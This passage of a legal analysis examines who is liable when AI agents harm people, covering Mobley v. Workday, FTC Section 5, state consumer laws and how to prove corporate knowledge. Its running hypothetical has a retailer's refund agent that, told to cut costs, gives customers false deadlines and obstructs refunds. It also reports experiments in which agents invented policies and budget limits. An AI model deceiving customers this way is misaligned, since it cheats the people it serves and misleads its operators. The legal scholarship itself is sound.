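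In May 2025 Lin provisionally let the age claim proceed as a collective action, a group lawsuit that each person has to choose to join. The test at this stage is lenient. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025), the applicants had substantially alleged that a single policy affected them all, namely the use of Workday's AI to score, sort, rank or screen them. Workday objected that it does not recommend anyone, but it had stated during the exchange of evidence that its Candidate Skills Match feature rates how well an applicant's skills fit a job as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Lin held that participating in a decision covers more than rejecting someone automatically, so a vendor might be an agent even if the customer's employee makes the final choice.

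According to Chang, Workday processed about 1.1 billion applications in the relevant period. In July 2025, Lin extended the collective to cover Spotlight and Fetch, two features from HiredScore, which Workday had bought in 2024. Workday could exclude a customer's applicants only by showing that the customer had received no scores or rankings, or had never used the AI features to score or screen anyone.

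Workday lost most of the rulings in 2026. Law360's *Some AI Hiring Discrimination Claims Survive Dismissal Attempt* (2026) reports that in March Lin let the disparate impact claims continue and gave the applicants a chance to fix certain disability and California claims. Bussing, in *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, concludes that the order changed little. Workday did win an important ruling on evidence in June, when the court held that attorney-client privilege protects the company's bias-testing data, according to Law360's running record of the case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

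A ruling of June 22 matters more for attribution. Workday had argued that an agent's liability under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act depends on its customer's. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Lin rejected this argument, relying on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks*, a 2023 California Supreme Court decision. A company that carries out regulated activity for an employer is directly liable for its own part in it. Applicants from other states could also rely on the Act, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. In July Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately on whether job applicants can bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination statute.

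Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports that on November 10 Workday opposed the applicants' request to sue as nationwide classes and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Workday says it only supplies software and made none of the hiring decisions at issue. It also says that two different companies built the challenged features, that each customer configures them, and that there is no evidence its AI scored the people who joined. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gives the hearing date as March 9, 2027. No court has yet found that Workday discriminated against anyone, or that it was in fact its customers' agent. The rulings so far mostly address what would follow if the applicants' allegations were true.

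### Whether agency law supports the ruling

Lin ruled in July 2024, two weeks after the Supreme Court decided in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that courts should no longer defer to a federal agency's reading of an ambiguous statute. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley's agency theory. The agency withdrew its guidance on AI hiring tools in January 2025, and that April the president ordered federal agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority. If the ruling depended on the EEOC's views, it would now be vulnerable. Workday has already made a similar argument against the age claim.

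Chang argues that the agency theory does not depend on the EEOC. Title VII does not define "agent". In *Nationwide Mutual Insurance v. Darden* (1992), a case about the word "employee" in a benefits statute, the Supreme Court held that an undefined term with a settled common-law meaning normally keeps that meaning. Chang takes the meaning of "agent" from the Restatement. *Loper Bright* told courts to find the best reading of a statute with the ordinary tools of interpretation, and the *Darden* rule is one of them. The Supreme Court has also applied agency law to Title VII before, using an earlier edition of the Restatement in 1998 to decide when employers are liable for harassment by supervisors. *Workday AI Bias Suit Suggests Hiring Lessons for Employers* also supports Chang's argument, reporting that Lin accepted the agency theory without mentioning the EEOC or its brief.

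A legal agent must act with the principal's agreement, for the principal's benefit and under the principal's control. An employer that signs a contract with Workday and uploads its vacancies has agreed to the arrangement, and the screening benefits the employer. But the employer cannot inspect Workday's decision rules or supervise them as they run. Workday therefore looks like an independent contractor, and a defendant can argue that it is not an agent.

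Chang replies that the Restatement requires the principal to have a right of control, but not to exercise it. A person can be a legal agent even if the principal has no right to direct their professional judgment. Employers can cancel their contract with Workday, reconfigure or disable Workday's features, audit its results and overrule individual rejections. Chang uses the term "Functional Control Inversion" for this arrangement, in which the employer keeps the right of control while the vendor makes the decisions.

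This reply is only partly convincing. Nearly every business that subscribes to software, including the employer with the spreadsheet, can cancel it or change its settings. If those powers amount to control, the requirement excludes hardly any supplier. Lin's reasoning also fits the requirement badly. Workday had cited a case that spared individual supervisors from liability. Lin set it aside partly because nobody alleged that customers tightly controlled Workday's tools. She asked which function the employer had delegated and treated the vendor's independence as a reason to hold it liable. A higher court could agree with Chang that "agent" has its common-law meaning, require stricter control, and rule for Workday.

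Chang also points to California's employment regulations of October 2025, under which anyone who performs an employer's traditional function, including through an automated decision system, counts as an agent. Chang treats the regulations, Lin's rulings and the applicants' latest complaint as three independent sources that agree. They are not very independent, because the regulators finished their text after Lin's ruling and used similar wording, and the applicants' lawyers had good reason to plead what the judge had already accepted. Still, the regulations apply in California even if the federal theory fails.

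Chang's distinction between supplying a tool and making a decision may prove more durable. A vendor supplies a tool if it provides a database of candidates without scores, but it makes the decision if its software rejects people before anyone at the employer has looked at them. Products that rank candidates for a human recruiter are the hard case, and Chang would ask what recruiters do with the ranking. If they are free to ignore it but almost never do, the vendor has in effect decided. A plaintiff could point to advertising that promises a large cut in screening time, or to statistics showing that nobody below a certain score gets an interview. The statistics would not be conclusive, because a recruiter who reads every file carefully might agree with the software. Records of how long recruiters spent on each file would help tell the difference.

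### Deployer, user, vendor and developer

Agency is so important in Mobley because the employment statutes regulate employers. But Section 5 of the FTC Act and most UDAP laws apply to businesses generally, so an enforcer in the refund example need not prove that the vendor was the retailer's legal agent. It can ask whether each company itself acted deceptively or unfairly.

Sending the messages will nearly always count as an act of the retailer, as deployer. The messages concerned its own returns policy, went out in its name and left it with the money. The vendor may have promised in their contract to cover the retailer's losses. Chang sees such promises, known as indemnities, as the normal way for a vendor and its customer to divide the risk. Shoppers can still claim from the retailer even if it has an indemnity.

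The user is the employee who told the agent to cut refund costs. Writing instructions was part of the job, so the instruction counts as the retailer's act. Employees remain liable for their own torts, but asking for savings is not wrongful in itself. Discrimination law can protect individuals further. In 1993, the federal appeals court for the western states held that supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII. A consumer who sends an agent shopping is also a user, and in that case the main question is how much authority the consumer gave the agent.

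A vendor takes on more risk when it contributes to the deception. If it hid an instruction in the system prompt for the agent to invent deadlines, it deceived the customers itself. When a vendor has only supplied a general tool, the FTC has sometimes relied on the "means and instrumentalities" theory, under which a company violates Section 5 by giving others the means to deceive consumers. The FTC used this theory against Rytr, an AI writing service, and also alleged that the service was unfair because it could produce large numbers of reviews without regard to their accuracy. Rytr settled and accepted a ban on offering any service for generating reviews.

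DiResta (2026), in *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*, describes how the FTC came to set that order aside. Under the federal AI Action Plan of July 2025, the agency was to review its existing orders and, where appropriate, seek to undo any that unduly burdened AI innovation. In December 2025 the FTC concluded that the Rytr complaint had not described a violation. Besides the missing allegation about Rytr's knowledge, the complaint did not allege that the product was inherently deceptive or that Rytr itself had created deceptive marketing material. The agency adopted an earlier dissent by Andrew Ferguson, now its chairman, who had objected to outlawing a tool "merely because of the possibility that someone might use it for fraud".

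The reversal narrows the theory but does not end it. A vendor that receives forty complaints about false deadlines and changes nothing has reason to know what its product is doing. The decision binds nobody outside the FTC. No court reviewed it, a later commission could take another view, and state attorneys general enforce their own statutes. In any case, the theory suits misaligned agents poorly, because it was designed for customers who use a tool to deceive, and the retailer did not set out to deceive anyone.

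The developer is usually furthest from the customers. *Walters v. OpenAI* is the best-known attempt to hold a developer liable for a false statement. A journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it falsely described Mark Walters, a radio host, as accused of embezzlement. The journalist realised the error within about ninety minutes and did not publish the claim. In May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI. Chang treats the case as an example of AI as a mere tool, since the journalist chose the question and judged the answer. The court, however, decided the case on defamation law. It held that a reader in the journalist's position, who had seen warnings that ChatGPT makes mistakes, would not have taken the output as fact, and that Walters had proved neither fault nor damage. A shopper who reads a deadline in a retailer's own chat window has much better reason to believe it. A developer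 in the refund example would therefore do better to argue that it made no statement to the shoppers than to rely on *Walters*.

Some developers release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Chang argues that the publisher of such a model is not the agent of a business that runs it, because the business has delegated nothing to the publisher. A retailer that builds its refund agent on such a model is both deployer and vendor, so it has no separate vendor to share the cost with. It also holds most of the records an investigator will want.

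A developer can still be liable for its own acts and statements. In its July 2026 draft policy statement, the FTC accepted that incorrect outputs do not necessarily violate Section 5, but warned that a company may deceive consumers by misrepresenting how likely errors are. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that the company knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. Neither theory requires a court to treat an agent's statements as the developer's own.

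The table applies these rules to the three causes of false deadlines that the replays can separate. It gives likely results under Section 5, since no court has decided such a case.

| Cause of the false deadlines | Retailer | Vendor | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The retailer supplied an outdated returns policy | Responsible; the statement and the file were both its own | Probably not, unless it had promised to keep the policy current | Very unlikely |
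| The vendor hid a line in the system prompt telling the agent to lie | Still responsible to customers, but has a strong claim against the vendor | Responsible for its own deception | Unlikely, unless it knew |
| The retailer told the agent to cut refund costs | Responsible, although it never asked for lies | Possible, if tests or complaints had warned it | Possible, if it had misdescribed the model's honesty |

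### Laws against the autonomy defence

Some legislatures have now barred the kind of argument Air Canada tried. Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that it autonomously caused the plaintiff's alleged harm. Utah's Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024 bars the defence that generative AI made the unlawful statement or carried out the unlawful act, but only under statutes that the state's consumer protection division enforces. Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since October 2026, stops employers from using AI as a defence to discrimination claims, and calls it the strictest state rule on employers' liability. California's rule is broader in that it is not limited to employers or to discrimination.

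For a deployer, these laws mostly confirm what the instrument view implies. But because of them, a plaintiff does not have to argue, with expert witnesses on both sides, about how independent an agent was.

The plaintiff still has to prove the rest of the claim. AB 316 leaves defendants free to present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. In the refund example, the retailer could argue that some of the 1,200 customers would never have returned their goods, or that the vendor was partly to blame, but not that the agent had invented the deadline on its own.

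Foreseeability may cause more trouble. A developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen its model inventing deadlines in a refund chat. That argument is permitted, but it comes very close to the forbidden one that the model acted autonomously, and California's courts will have to decide how the two differ. Blycha and colleagues suggest applying a rule from general negligence law, under which a defendant needs to foresee only the kind of harm, not the exact way it comes about. They argue that published incidents already make harm from agents exceeding their instructions foreseeable. The vending-machine experiments, in which agents cited invented policies to refuse valid refunds, would help a plaintiff argue that false deadlines were foreseeable too.

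Utah's rule has a different limit, because the state's consumer sales statute lists many deceptive practices that a supplier commits only by acting knowingly or intentionally. A retailer accused of one of these practices could not blame its agent for the false deadlines, but the state might still have to prove that a person at the retailer knew about them.

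## Proving a state of mind when no person intended the harm

The retailer is responsible for the 1,200 false messages, but some laws also require proof that someone there knew the deadline was false, and perhaps no employee did.

### The laws in order of what they require

Lawyers usually rank states of mind on a scale from the Model Penal Code, a 1962 model for state criminal laws. A negligent person should have noticed a serious risk but did not. A reckless person notices the risk and goes ahead anyway. Someone acts knowingly if they are practically certain of the result, and purposely if they want it. The table applies roughly this scale to consumer and discrimination law, starting with laws that require no proof of a state of mind.

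| State of mind | Law | Operative words | What the plaintiff must prove about someone's mind |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Section 5 of the FTC Act | "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" | Nothing |
| None | Title VII, disparate impact | "causes a disparate impact" | Nothing |
| Negligence | Negligent misrepresentation, as the Restatement (Second) of Torts defines it | "fails to exercise reasonable care or competence" | Nothing, but a careful business would have acted differently |
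| Recklessness | Parts of Colorado's UDAP law | "knowingly or recklessly" | Someone saw a serious risk that the statement was false and went ahead |
| Knowledge | Many of the practices listed in Utah's UDAP law | "knowingly or intentionally" | Someone knew |
| Intent | Common-law fraud | "knows or believes that the matter is not as he represents it" | Someone knew the statement was false and meant the victim to rely on it |
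| Intent | Federal wire fraud statute | "scheme or artifice to defraud" | Someone meant to cheat people out of money or property |
| Intent | Title VII, disparate treatment | "because of such individual's race" or another listed trait | Someone acted because of the trait |

Fraud is easier to prove than it looks in the table, because many states treat a speaker who doesn't care whether a statement is true like one who knows it is false. The retailer also plainly wants customers to act on its agent's answers. A fraud case over the false deadlines would therefore depend on whether anyone at the retailer knew the agent's statements were false or didn't care whether they were true.

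Disparate treatment is harder to prove. *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979) was a constitutional case about a hiring preference for veterans, nearly all of whom were men. The Supreme Court held that a legislature that knows a policy will hurt women intends to discriminate only if it chose the policy at least partly "because of" that harm, not merely "in spite of" it. Courts often apply this test to claims under anti-discrimination statutes.

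State UDAP laws differ in the state of mind they require. Massachusetts copies the wording of Section 5 and requires no particular state of mind. Kansas forbids a list of false representations if the seller makes them "knowingly or with reason to know", a standard close to negligence. In Illinois, the seller must intend the customer to rely on the statement but need not know that it is false. In New Jersey, a false statement violates the act even if the seller believed it, but an omission must be "knowing". New Jersey would not have to prove knowledge in the retailer's case, because the agent gave customers a false deadline, but it would have to if the agent had only failed to tell them about their right to a refund.

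### How a company comes to know something

Courts determine a company's state of mind by looking to the people who work for it. In 1909 the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of the New York Central railroad for illegal rebates that its managers had paid. Since then, federal courts have generally treated the acts and intent of employees doing their jobs as the company's own. In the refund example, the employee who told the agent to cut costs wanted to save money and may not have known that customers were receiving false dates. The agent's written reasoning may contain the correct deadline, but if the agent is only a tool, a court has no employee's knowledge to attribute to the retailer.

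Some courts pool what several employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer repeatedly withdrew more than $10,000 in cash by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank failed to report the withdrawals as the law required. The trial judge told the jury to add together what all the employees knew, and the appeals court approved. Pooling could help prove knowledge in the refund example if a quality reviewer had read the agent's messages without knowing the returns policy, while a colleague knew the policy but had never read the messages. Together they would have known that the deadlines were false. If no employee had read the messages, there would be nothing to add to the colleague's knowledge, because storing a message in a company database hardly counts as knowing what it says.

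Combining what several employees knew works better for proving a company's knowledge than for proving its intent. In 2010 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. refused to let the government prove guilty knowledge under the False Claims Act by combining the innocent knowledge of several employees. A plaintiff who alleges fraud will often have to identify at least one dishonest person.

Deliberate ignorance, or wilful blindness, can count as knowledge. The Supreme Court set the usual test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011). The defendant must believe that a fact is highly likely to be true and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. The company in that case had copied a rival's deep fryer, then asked a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling the lawyer about the copying. A retailer that suspected its agent of inventing deadlines and switched off the logs would probably meet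 this test.

*The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) would extend wilful blindness to companies that deploy an opaque system in a high-risk setting and decline to run available tests. That goes too far if nobody suspected a problem. Failing to run a test may be careless, but *Global-Tech* expressly distinguishes wilful blindness from negligence and recklessness.

Finally, a company may learn that its agent's messages are false and leave the agent running. This is the easiest route for a plaintiff, because a court can assess the state of mind of a manager who read a complaint and didn't stop the agent. But it covers only what happens after the warning. None of the four routes works for earlier messages that only the agent "knew" to be false, and several scholars have proposed substitutes.

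### Judging the operator by an objective standard

*The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* (Ayres and Balkin, 2024) proposes that where a law requires recklessness, knowledge or purpose from a human, the test for AI should be whether the people who designed, maintained and used the program took reasonable care. Where the law already holds people to a stricter standard than reasonable care, as it does with trustees, that standard would also apply to those who use AI for the job. The paper argues that people should not owe a lower duty of care because they replaced a person with a program.

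Ayres and Balkin argue that the law sometimes requires a guilty mind to protect human freedom. In *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), a case about threatening messages sent online, the Supreme Court held that prosecutors must prove that the sender had some understanding that the messages would be taken as threats. Otherwise, people might avoid lawful speech for fear that it would be treated as a threat. They point out that a program has no political liberty and will not censor itself out of fear, so this reason for requiring a guilty mind does not apply to it.

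But the retailer, not the program, pays the damages, and fear of liability could lead it to stop answering questions in its chat window. In consumer law this is a weak objection, because retailers are already liable for innocent falsehoods under Section 5 and have not stopped talking to customers. The objection is stronger where the penalty is prison or punitive damages, which the law normally reserves for people who did wrong deliberately or recklessly.

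The wording of the statutes is a bigger obstacle. A court can't read "knowingly" to mean "carelessly" just because the seller used software. Ayres and Balkin mention a bill that would have made this kind of change by statute, the Financial Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction Act, which Senators John Kennedy and Mark Warner introduced in 2023. It would have removed the scienter requirement for certain securities violations involving AI, except for anyone who had taken reasonable steps to prevent them. Congress did not pass it. For laws that require knowledge, the proposal is therefore better suited to legislators than to judges.

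Negligence law already uses an objective standard, and the argument there is mostly about what a defendant could have foreseen. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on personal injuries caused by AI agents, argues that a developer should not escape liability merely because its agent caused the harm in a novel or obscure way.

### Looking to the programmer

In a case from Singapore, the court looked for knowledge in the person who wrote the software. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with a program written by Maxime Boonen. Boonen had included a fallback price of 10 bitcoin for one ether, another cryptocurrency, for times when the exchange had too few orders to show a market price. This was about 250 times the normal rate of roughly 0.04 bitcoin. On April 19, 2017, a fault in Quoine's systems removed most orders from the exchange. The exchange's software then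 automatically bought ether from B2C2 at about the fallback price, on behalf of customers who had traded with borrowed money. Quoine cancelled the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

Quoine relied on the doctrine of unilateral mistake, under which a contract can be invalid if one side knew that the other was mistaken about it. No human knew about the trades when the two programs made them. The Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) therefore asked whether Boonen had written B2C2's program knowing, or having reason to know, that anyone who accepted the fallback price would be acting by mistake, and whether he had meant to exploit that mistake. The majority found that he had not. He had set the price mainly to keep the program running and to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened. To know of the mistake, he would have had to foresee "a perfect storm of events". He emailed Quoine about a "Major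 Quoine database breakdown" the next morning, after the contracts had been made.

The majority added two rules that could matter for AI agents. A programmer only has to foresee the type of mistake, not the particular one. The court also considers what the programmer, or whoever runs the program, learns after the program is written and before the contract is made. Someone who discovers the problem and leaves the program running to profit from it can't rely on having been innocent at the start.

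This reasoning is hard to apply to the refund agent. Boonen's program was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. The court could reason backwards from the trade to the programmer because the software could do only what he had told it to do. Nobody wrote code telling the refund agent to invent deadlines. The trial judge had already said that the law would probably need to develop for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own", and *Non-Deterministic Artificial Intelligence Systems and the Future of the Law* examines the problem for systems whose output is not fixed and which no human supervises. It is also unclear who would count as the programmer, because the developer trained the model, the vendor wrote most of the system prompt, and the retailer's employee set the cost target.

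The two added rules partly answer this. A court could ask whether each of these people knew that a cost target tends to produce false refusals, without requiring them to have foreseen any particular message. The rule about leaving a program running doesn't depend on determinism. But if nobody foresaw false statements or learned of them, there is no knowledge under either the Singapore test or the American rules.

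Lord Mance, who dissented, would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades. Any such trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong. In his view, computers are "outworkers, not overlords", and people who use them should not have to accept every result they produce. Applying his test to the refund example, a court would ask what an honest clerk with the order record and the returns policy would have known, and that clerk would have known that the deadline was wrong.

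That result is attractive, but Lord Mance was deciding whether to undo a trade, and undoing it would have cost B2C2 only a windfall. In a fraud case, the same test would treat a retailer as a liar whenever the correct date was somewhere in its files. The test would therefore suit an order to pay the refunds better than a claim for punitive damages. Singapore's decisions do not bind American courts in either case.

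### Reading the agent's goals and design

In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) look for signs of human fault in the system itself. They treat the goals a system pursues as evidence of intent, its ability to predict outcomes as evidence of what its makers could foresee, and its safeguards as evidence of how much care they took. An investigator would look for the goals in technical records such as the reward function, the formula that scores a model's behaviour during training. Mukherjee and Chang call their approach a "permeable" legal fiction because its purpose is to trace responsibility back to people.

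The more specifically a goal calls for unlawful conduct, the stronger the evidence of intent. Rewarding a system for getting around copyright protection is direct evidence that its developers intended infringement. A broad goal such as "maximize user engagement at all costs" suggests recklessness or negligence instead. "Cut refund costs" is weaker evidence still, since a retailer can do that honestly by describing its products better. By this measure, the instruction alone would not prove fraud.

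Mukherjee and Chang assess safeguards with a formula that Judge Learned Hand made famous in 1947. A defendant is negligent for omitting a precaution if B < P × L, where B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of harm without it, and L the size of the loss. Suppose the retailer could have paid $5,000 for software that checked every deadline against the order record. The loss was $48,000, so the software was worth buying if the chance of such a failure was more than 5,000 ÷ 48,000, or about 10%. A plaintiff could cite published experiments in which agents invented policies to avoid refunds to argue that the chance was higher. The retailer could reply that its own agent had passed its tests. The formula can establish negligence but not actual knowledge.

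Foresight is the weakest part of the framework. Mukherjee and Chang suggest that developers might be treated as knowing the risks described in their models' training data. A large language model's training data describes almost every way of cheating a customer, so on this view its developer could foresee nearly anything. They concede that courts have not yet worked out the limits. Their other example, in which a system's logs flag a particular message as risky and the company never acts on the flag, is much better, because a court can fairly say that the company should have known. Even then, "should have known" satisfies Kansas's UDAP law but not a statute that requires actual knowledge.

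The framework could still help a plaintiff decide where to look for evidence of intent. Developers choose reward functions and vendors choose safety settings, and emails about those choices may show what someone expected. This use of the framework requires no legal fiction, because courts already infer a person's intent from circumstantial evidence.

### Treating the agent's apparent intent as the company's

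Gervais and Nay go further. They would let courts treat an agent's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose and attribute it to the company that deployed the agent. The agent would not become a legal person, and they accept that it may have no mind in the ordinary sense. They propose five factors:

- how much the agent decides for itself;
- whether it keeps pursuing a goal when it meets obstacles;
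- whether its makers designed it to win people's trust;
- whether anyone can explain its behaviour;
- how risky the setting is, for example if it deals with children or with people's savings.

They support this with two experiments, which the AI coding tool Claude Code largely designed and ran. In fifty trials, an agent had to build a working web server while the setup introduced missing files, refused permissions and other faults. The agent sometimes gave up but never switched to a different goal. In a hundred simulated negotiations over a software licence, agents invented budget limits and cost constraints, though nobody had told them to bluff.

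Persistence is poor evidence of an intent to deceive. An agent working from an outdated returns policy would be making an honest mistake, but it would refuse refunds as consistently as one that lied. A bluff about a budget in a negotiation also differs from a false statement about a customer's rights, since human negotiators bluff in this way and courts often tolerate it. The factor about explaining the agent's behaviour is odder still. If nobody can explain why an agent did something, that may justify making the company produce its records, but it does not suggest that the agent acted on purpose.

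A better version of the theory would rely on tests like those in KnownLieBench, which at least separate apparent lies from errors. A court could then treat the agent's lie as it would treat a lie by a store clerk. Employers are already vicariously liable for fraud by their employees, so attributing the agent's lie to the retailer would be less radical than it sounds.

The objection is that an employer's liability for fraud depends on a dishonest employee. Mukherjee and Chang add that agency law is a poor analogy for AI because AI cannot be a legal agent. Gervais and Nay answer that attribution can vary with the law being applied, so conduct might count as intentional in a civil claim but not in a criminal one. That limits the damage if the theory is wrong, but there is still no dishonest person. A court could compensate the customers under a UDAP law without deciding whether software can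 lie, and most courts will probably prefer that.

Even Gervais and Nay would not use an agent's apparent intent to support a criminal conviction. They would ask whether the people who deployed it were reckless, and argue that each new experiment makes it harder for a company to claim that it was unaware of the risk. The outcome of *Walters v. OpenAI* suggests that general awareness may not be enough. Gibson Dunn, which represented OpenAI, reports that Walters, a radio host, had no evidence that the company knew or recklessly disregarded the risk that the ChatGPT user in the case would receive false output. OpenAI knew that ChatGPT makes mistakes, but it had worked to reduce them and warned its users. A retailer that did neither would be in a weaker position.

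*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers the criminal version of the problem, in which a user gives an agent a lawful goal and the agent commits a crime in pursuing it. Because the agent can't have criminal intent and the user had none, Krook proposes new offences, including strict liability for users where the risk is common knowledge. That would close the gap in liability, but it would also make criminals of people who were at most careless.

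Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, notes that frontier AI laws in California and New York cover the risk of a model doing something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. With this wording, legislators don't have to say that a model has a guilty mind. But theft requires intent, so someone still has to imagine what the human would have been thinking. The two laws mainly require large developers to plan for severe risks and report incidents, and would not help the retailer's customers.

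### The refund example at three moments

Suppose the agent sends 20 false deadlines a day for 60 days. On day 20, a manager receives a customer's complaint, with a copy of the chat and a receipt showing the customer met the real deadline. The manager asks for an investigation and leaves the agent running. On day 25, the manager learns that the cost target is causing the false deadlines, notes that refund spending is down, and leaves the target unchanged.

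| What the law requires | Days 1–20: nobody has noticed (400 messages, $16,000) | Days 21–25: a manager has the complaint (100 messages, $4,000) | Days 26–60: the manager keeps the goal (700 messages, $28,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No state of mind: Section 5 and similar UDAP laws | Violation | Violation | Violation |
| Negligence | Possible, if a careful retailer would have checked | Likely, if pausing the agent was easy | Yes |
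| Recklessness | Unlikely | Arguable | Yes |
| Knowledge | No, unless a court pools what employees knew | Arguable | Yes |
| Common-law fraud | No | Weak | Strong |
| Wire fraud | No | No | Possible |

The retailer's ignorance during the first twenty days does not affect its liability under Section 5. It does defeat a fraud claim, and in Utah it may also defeat a claim that requires knowing deception. Neither the Singapore test nor the goals in the system prompt would change that. Ayres and Balkin's standard could make the retailer liable if legislators adopted it and the retailer had failed to take reasonable care. Attributing the agent's apparent intent to the retailer could also make it liable, if a court accepted that theory.

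The next five days are the hardest to judge. One complaint proves that one message was false, and the manager may reasonably suspect a single error. Whether it was reckless to leave the agent running depends on how easily the retailer could have paused it or sent refund requests to staff. If the manager had received forty similar complaints, or had told the investigator not to look at the logs, a plaintiff could argue that the manager knew by day 21 that the agent was sending false messages.

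From day 26 a plaintiff no longer needs any theory of AI intent, because the manager knows that the agent will keep giving false deadlines, knows why, and can stop it. It does not matter that the manager can't predict which customers will receive them. But the manager has this knowledge only for the last 700 messages, so a claim that depends on it would be worth $28,000 in lost refunds, not $48,000. The same dates may matter for penalties and for refunds sought by the FTC, some of which also depend on knowledge.

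Wire fraud still requires an intent to cheat. A manager who keeps the target because the false deadlines save money has arguably adopted the agent's conduct as their own scheme. A manager who keeps the target but orders the vendor to stop the false statements has not, even if the vendor's fix fails.

A hiring manager might learn that a screening agent rejects far more women than men and keep it because it is cheap. Under the *Feeney* test, the manager's knowledge of the harm is not enough to show disparate treatment, because the manager kept the agent in spite of its effect on women, not because of it. The rejected applicants would have to rely on disparate impact or find evidence that the manager welcomed the result.

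## Proving that an agent's conduct was deceptive or unfair

For the first twenty days, nobody at the retailer knew that its agent was giving customers false deadlines. That ignorance is no defence under Section 5, but the FTC would still have to prove that the messages were deceptive or unfair. The two tests have different elements, and a practice that deceives nobody can still be unfair.

### What the agent conveyed

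A deception claim has three elements: the business conveyed or left out something, this was likely to mislead reasonable customers, and it was material, meaning likely to affect what they do. An investigator starts with what customers would have understood from the exchange. A false deadline is an express claim, so the transcript is enough to show what the agent conveyed. Implied claims are harder to prove. For example, if the agent tells a customer with a 60-day right to a refund that "most shops only accept returns for 14 days", the sentence may be true, but a customer on day 30 will probably conclude that it is too late to get a refund. The FTC and the courts judge the net impression of the whole exchange. If reasonable customers could understand it in two ways and one of them is false, the seller is liable for the false one.

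Unlike an advertisement, which reads the same for everyone, an agent writes a new answer each time, so there may be thousands of net impressions to judge. An investigator could have two people independently read a random sample of conversations and record what a customer would have believed at the end of each. If the readers often disagree, the implied claim is probably too weak to support a case.

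Leaving something out can also deceive, but the FTC treats half-truths differently from silence. An agent that offers store credit without mentioning the customer's right to a cash refund has told a half-truth, because the offer suggests that store credit is the only option. An agent that never raises refunds with a customer who never asks has only stayed silent. In *International Harvester* (1984), a tractor maker had known for years that hot fuel could spurt from the tank when someone loosened the cap, and had not effectively warned owners. The FTC held that this silence was unfair, but that it was not deceptive because the company had done nothing to create a false belief.

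The retailer also never told customers that its agent had instructions to cut refund costs. Shoppers expect a shop to limit its costs, so this omission is probably not deceptive by itself. It might have been deceptive if the agent had introduced itself as "your personal refund advocate".

The false deadlines are clearly material, because a customer who believes one stops asking for $40. Other false statements might not be material. If the agent wrote that it had once lost a receipt too, that would hardly affect anyone's decision to claim.

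None of this depends on which of the three possible causes made the date wrong.

### When a disclaimer works

The retailer's best reply is that a reasonable customer would not have relied on the agent. The correct deadline was on the retailer's website, and the chat window displayed the message "AI can make mistakes".

A disclaimer helps only if it changes how a reasonable customer understands the message. In *FTC v. Cyberspace.com* (2006), a company mailed people small cheques, usually for $3.50, attached to a form that looked like an invoice. Cashing the cheque signed the recipient up for internet service with a monthly fee. The back of the cheque explained this in fine print, but about 225,000 people and small businesses cashed one. A federal appeals court held that the mailing was deceptive even though the fine print was true.

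A general warning about mistakes works best when the user has other ways to find the answer and no special reason to trust this one, as when someone asks a general-purpose chatbot about a radio host's legal troubles (*Walters v. OpenAI*). It works less well when a customer asks a shop's agent about the shop's own refund deadline. The shop sets the deadline, so customers will naturally treat the answer as final, and they can't tell from the warning which answers are wrong. If the agent was refusing refunds to meet a target, the warning would not alert customers to that either, because they would expect mistakes to favour them about as often as the shop.

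A more useful disclosure would appear next to the deadline and include the date of purchase, a link to the policy that applies to the order and a button to reach an employee. Customers could use these to catch the error. The retailer would still have sent a false statement, but fewer reasonable customers would act on it.

The parties can use a copy test, a survey method from advertising cases, to evaluate a disclaimer. Suppose 300 people read one of the false chats without the warning, and 252 of them (84%) believe they have lost their refund. Another 300 read it with the warning, and 237 (79%) believe the same. The five-point gap could easily be chance in groups of this size, and even if it is real, most people who saw the warning still held the false belief. The FTC would not normally need such a survey for an express claim, but a retailer that relies on its disclaimer might want one.

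### Harm without a false statement

Conduct can be unfair under the FTC Act even if no one made a false statement. The unfairness test, which Congress wrote into the Act in 1994, depends on whether the conduct injures consumers, whether they could avoid the injury, and whether the conduct's benefits outweigh it.

Small losses can add up to a substantial injury. Orkin, a pest-control company, promised customers a fixed annual fee and then raised it. The increases brought in more than $7 million over four years from about 207,000 customers, or roughly $34 each. In 1988 a federal appeals court upheld the FTC's finding that the increases were unfair. The refund customers lost slightly more per person, but their total loss of $48,000 is far less than the sums the FTC usually pursues, so a state attorney general might be more interested in the case.

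An agent can also obstruct a refund without lying. It might ask for the receipt, ask again, open a new case and ask a third time, until the customer gives up. Customers can hardly avoid this, because they chose the retailer before they could know how its agent would treat them. In a 2016 case about purchases that children had made in Amazon's app store, a federal court counted the hours parents spent seeking refunds as part of the injury. The retailer would have a better defence if customers could reach an employee within a minute or two, because they could then avoid most of the harm.

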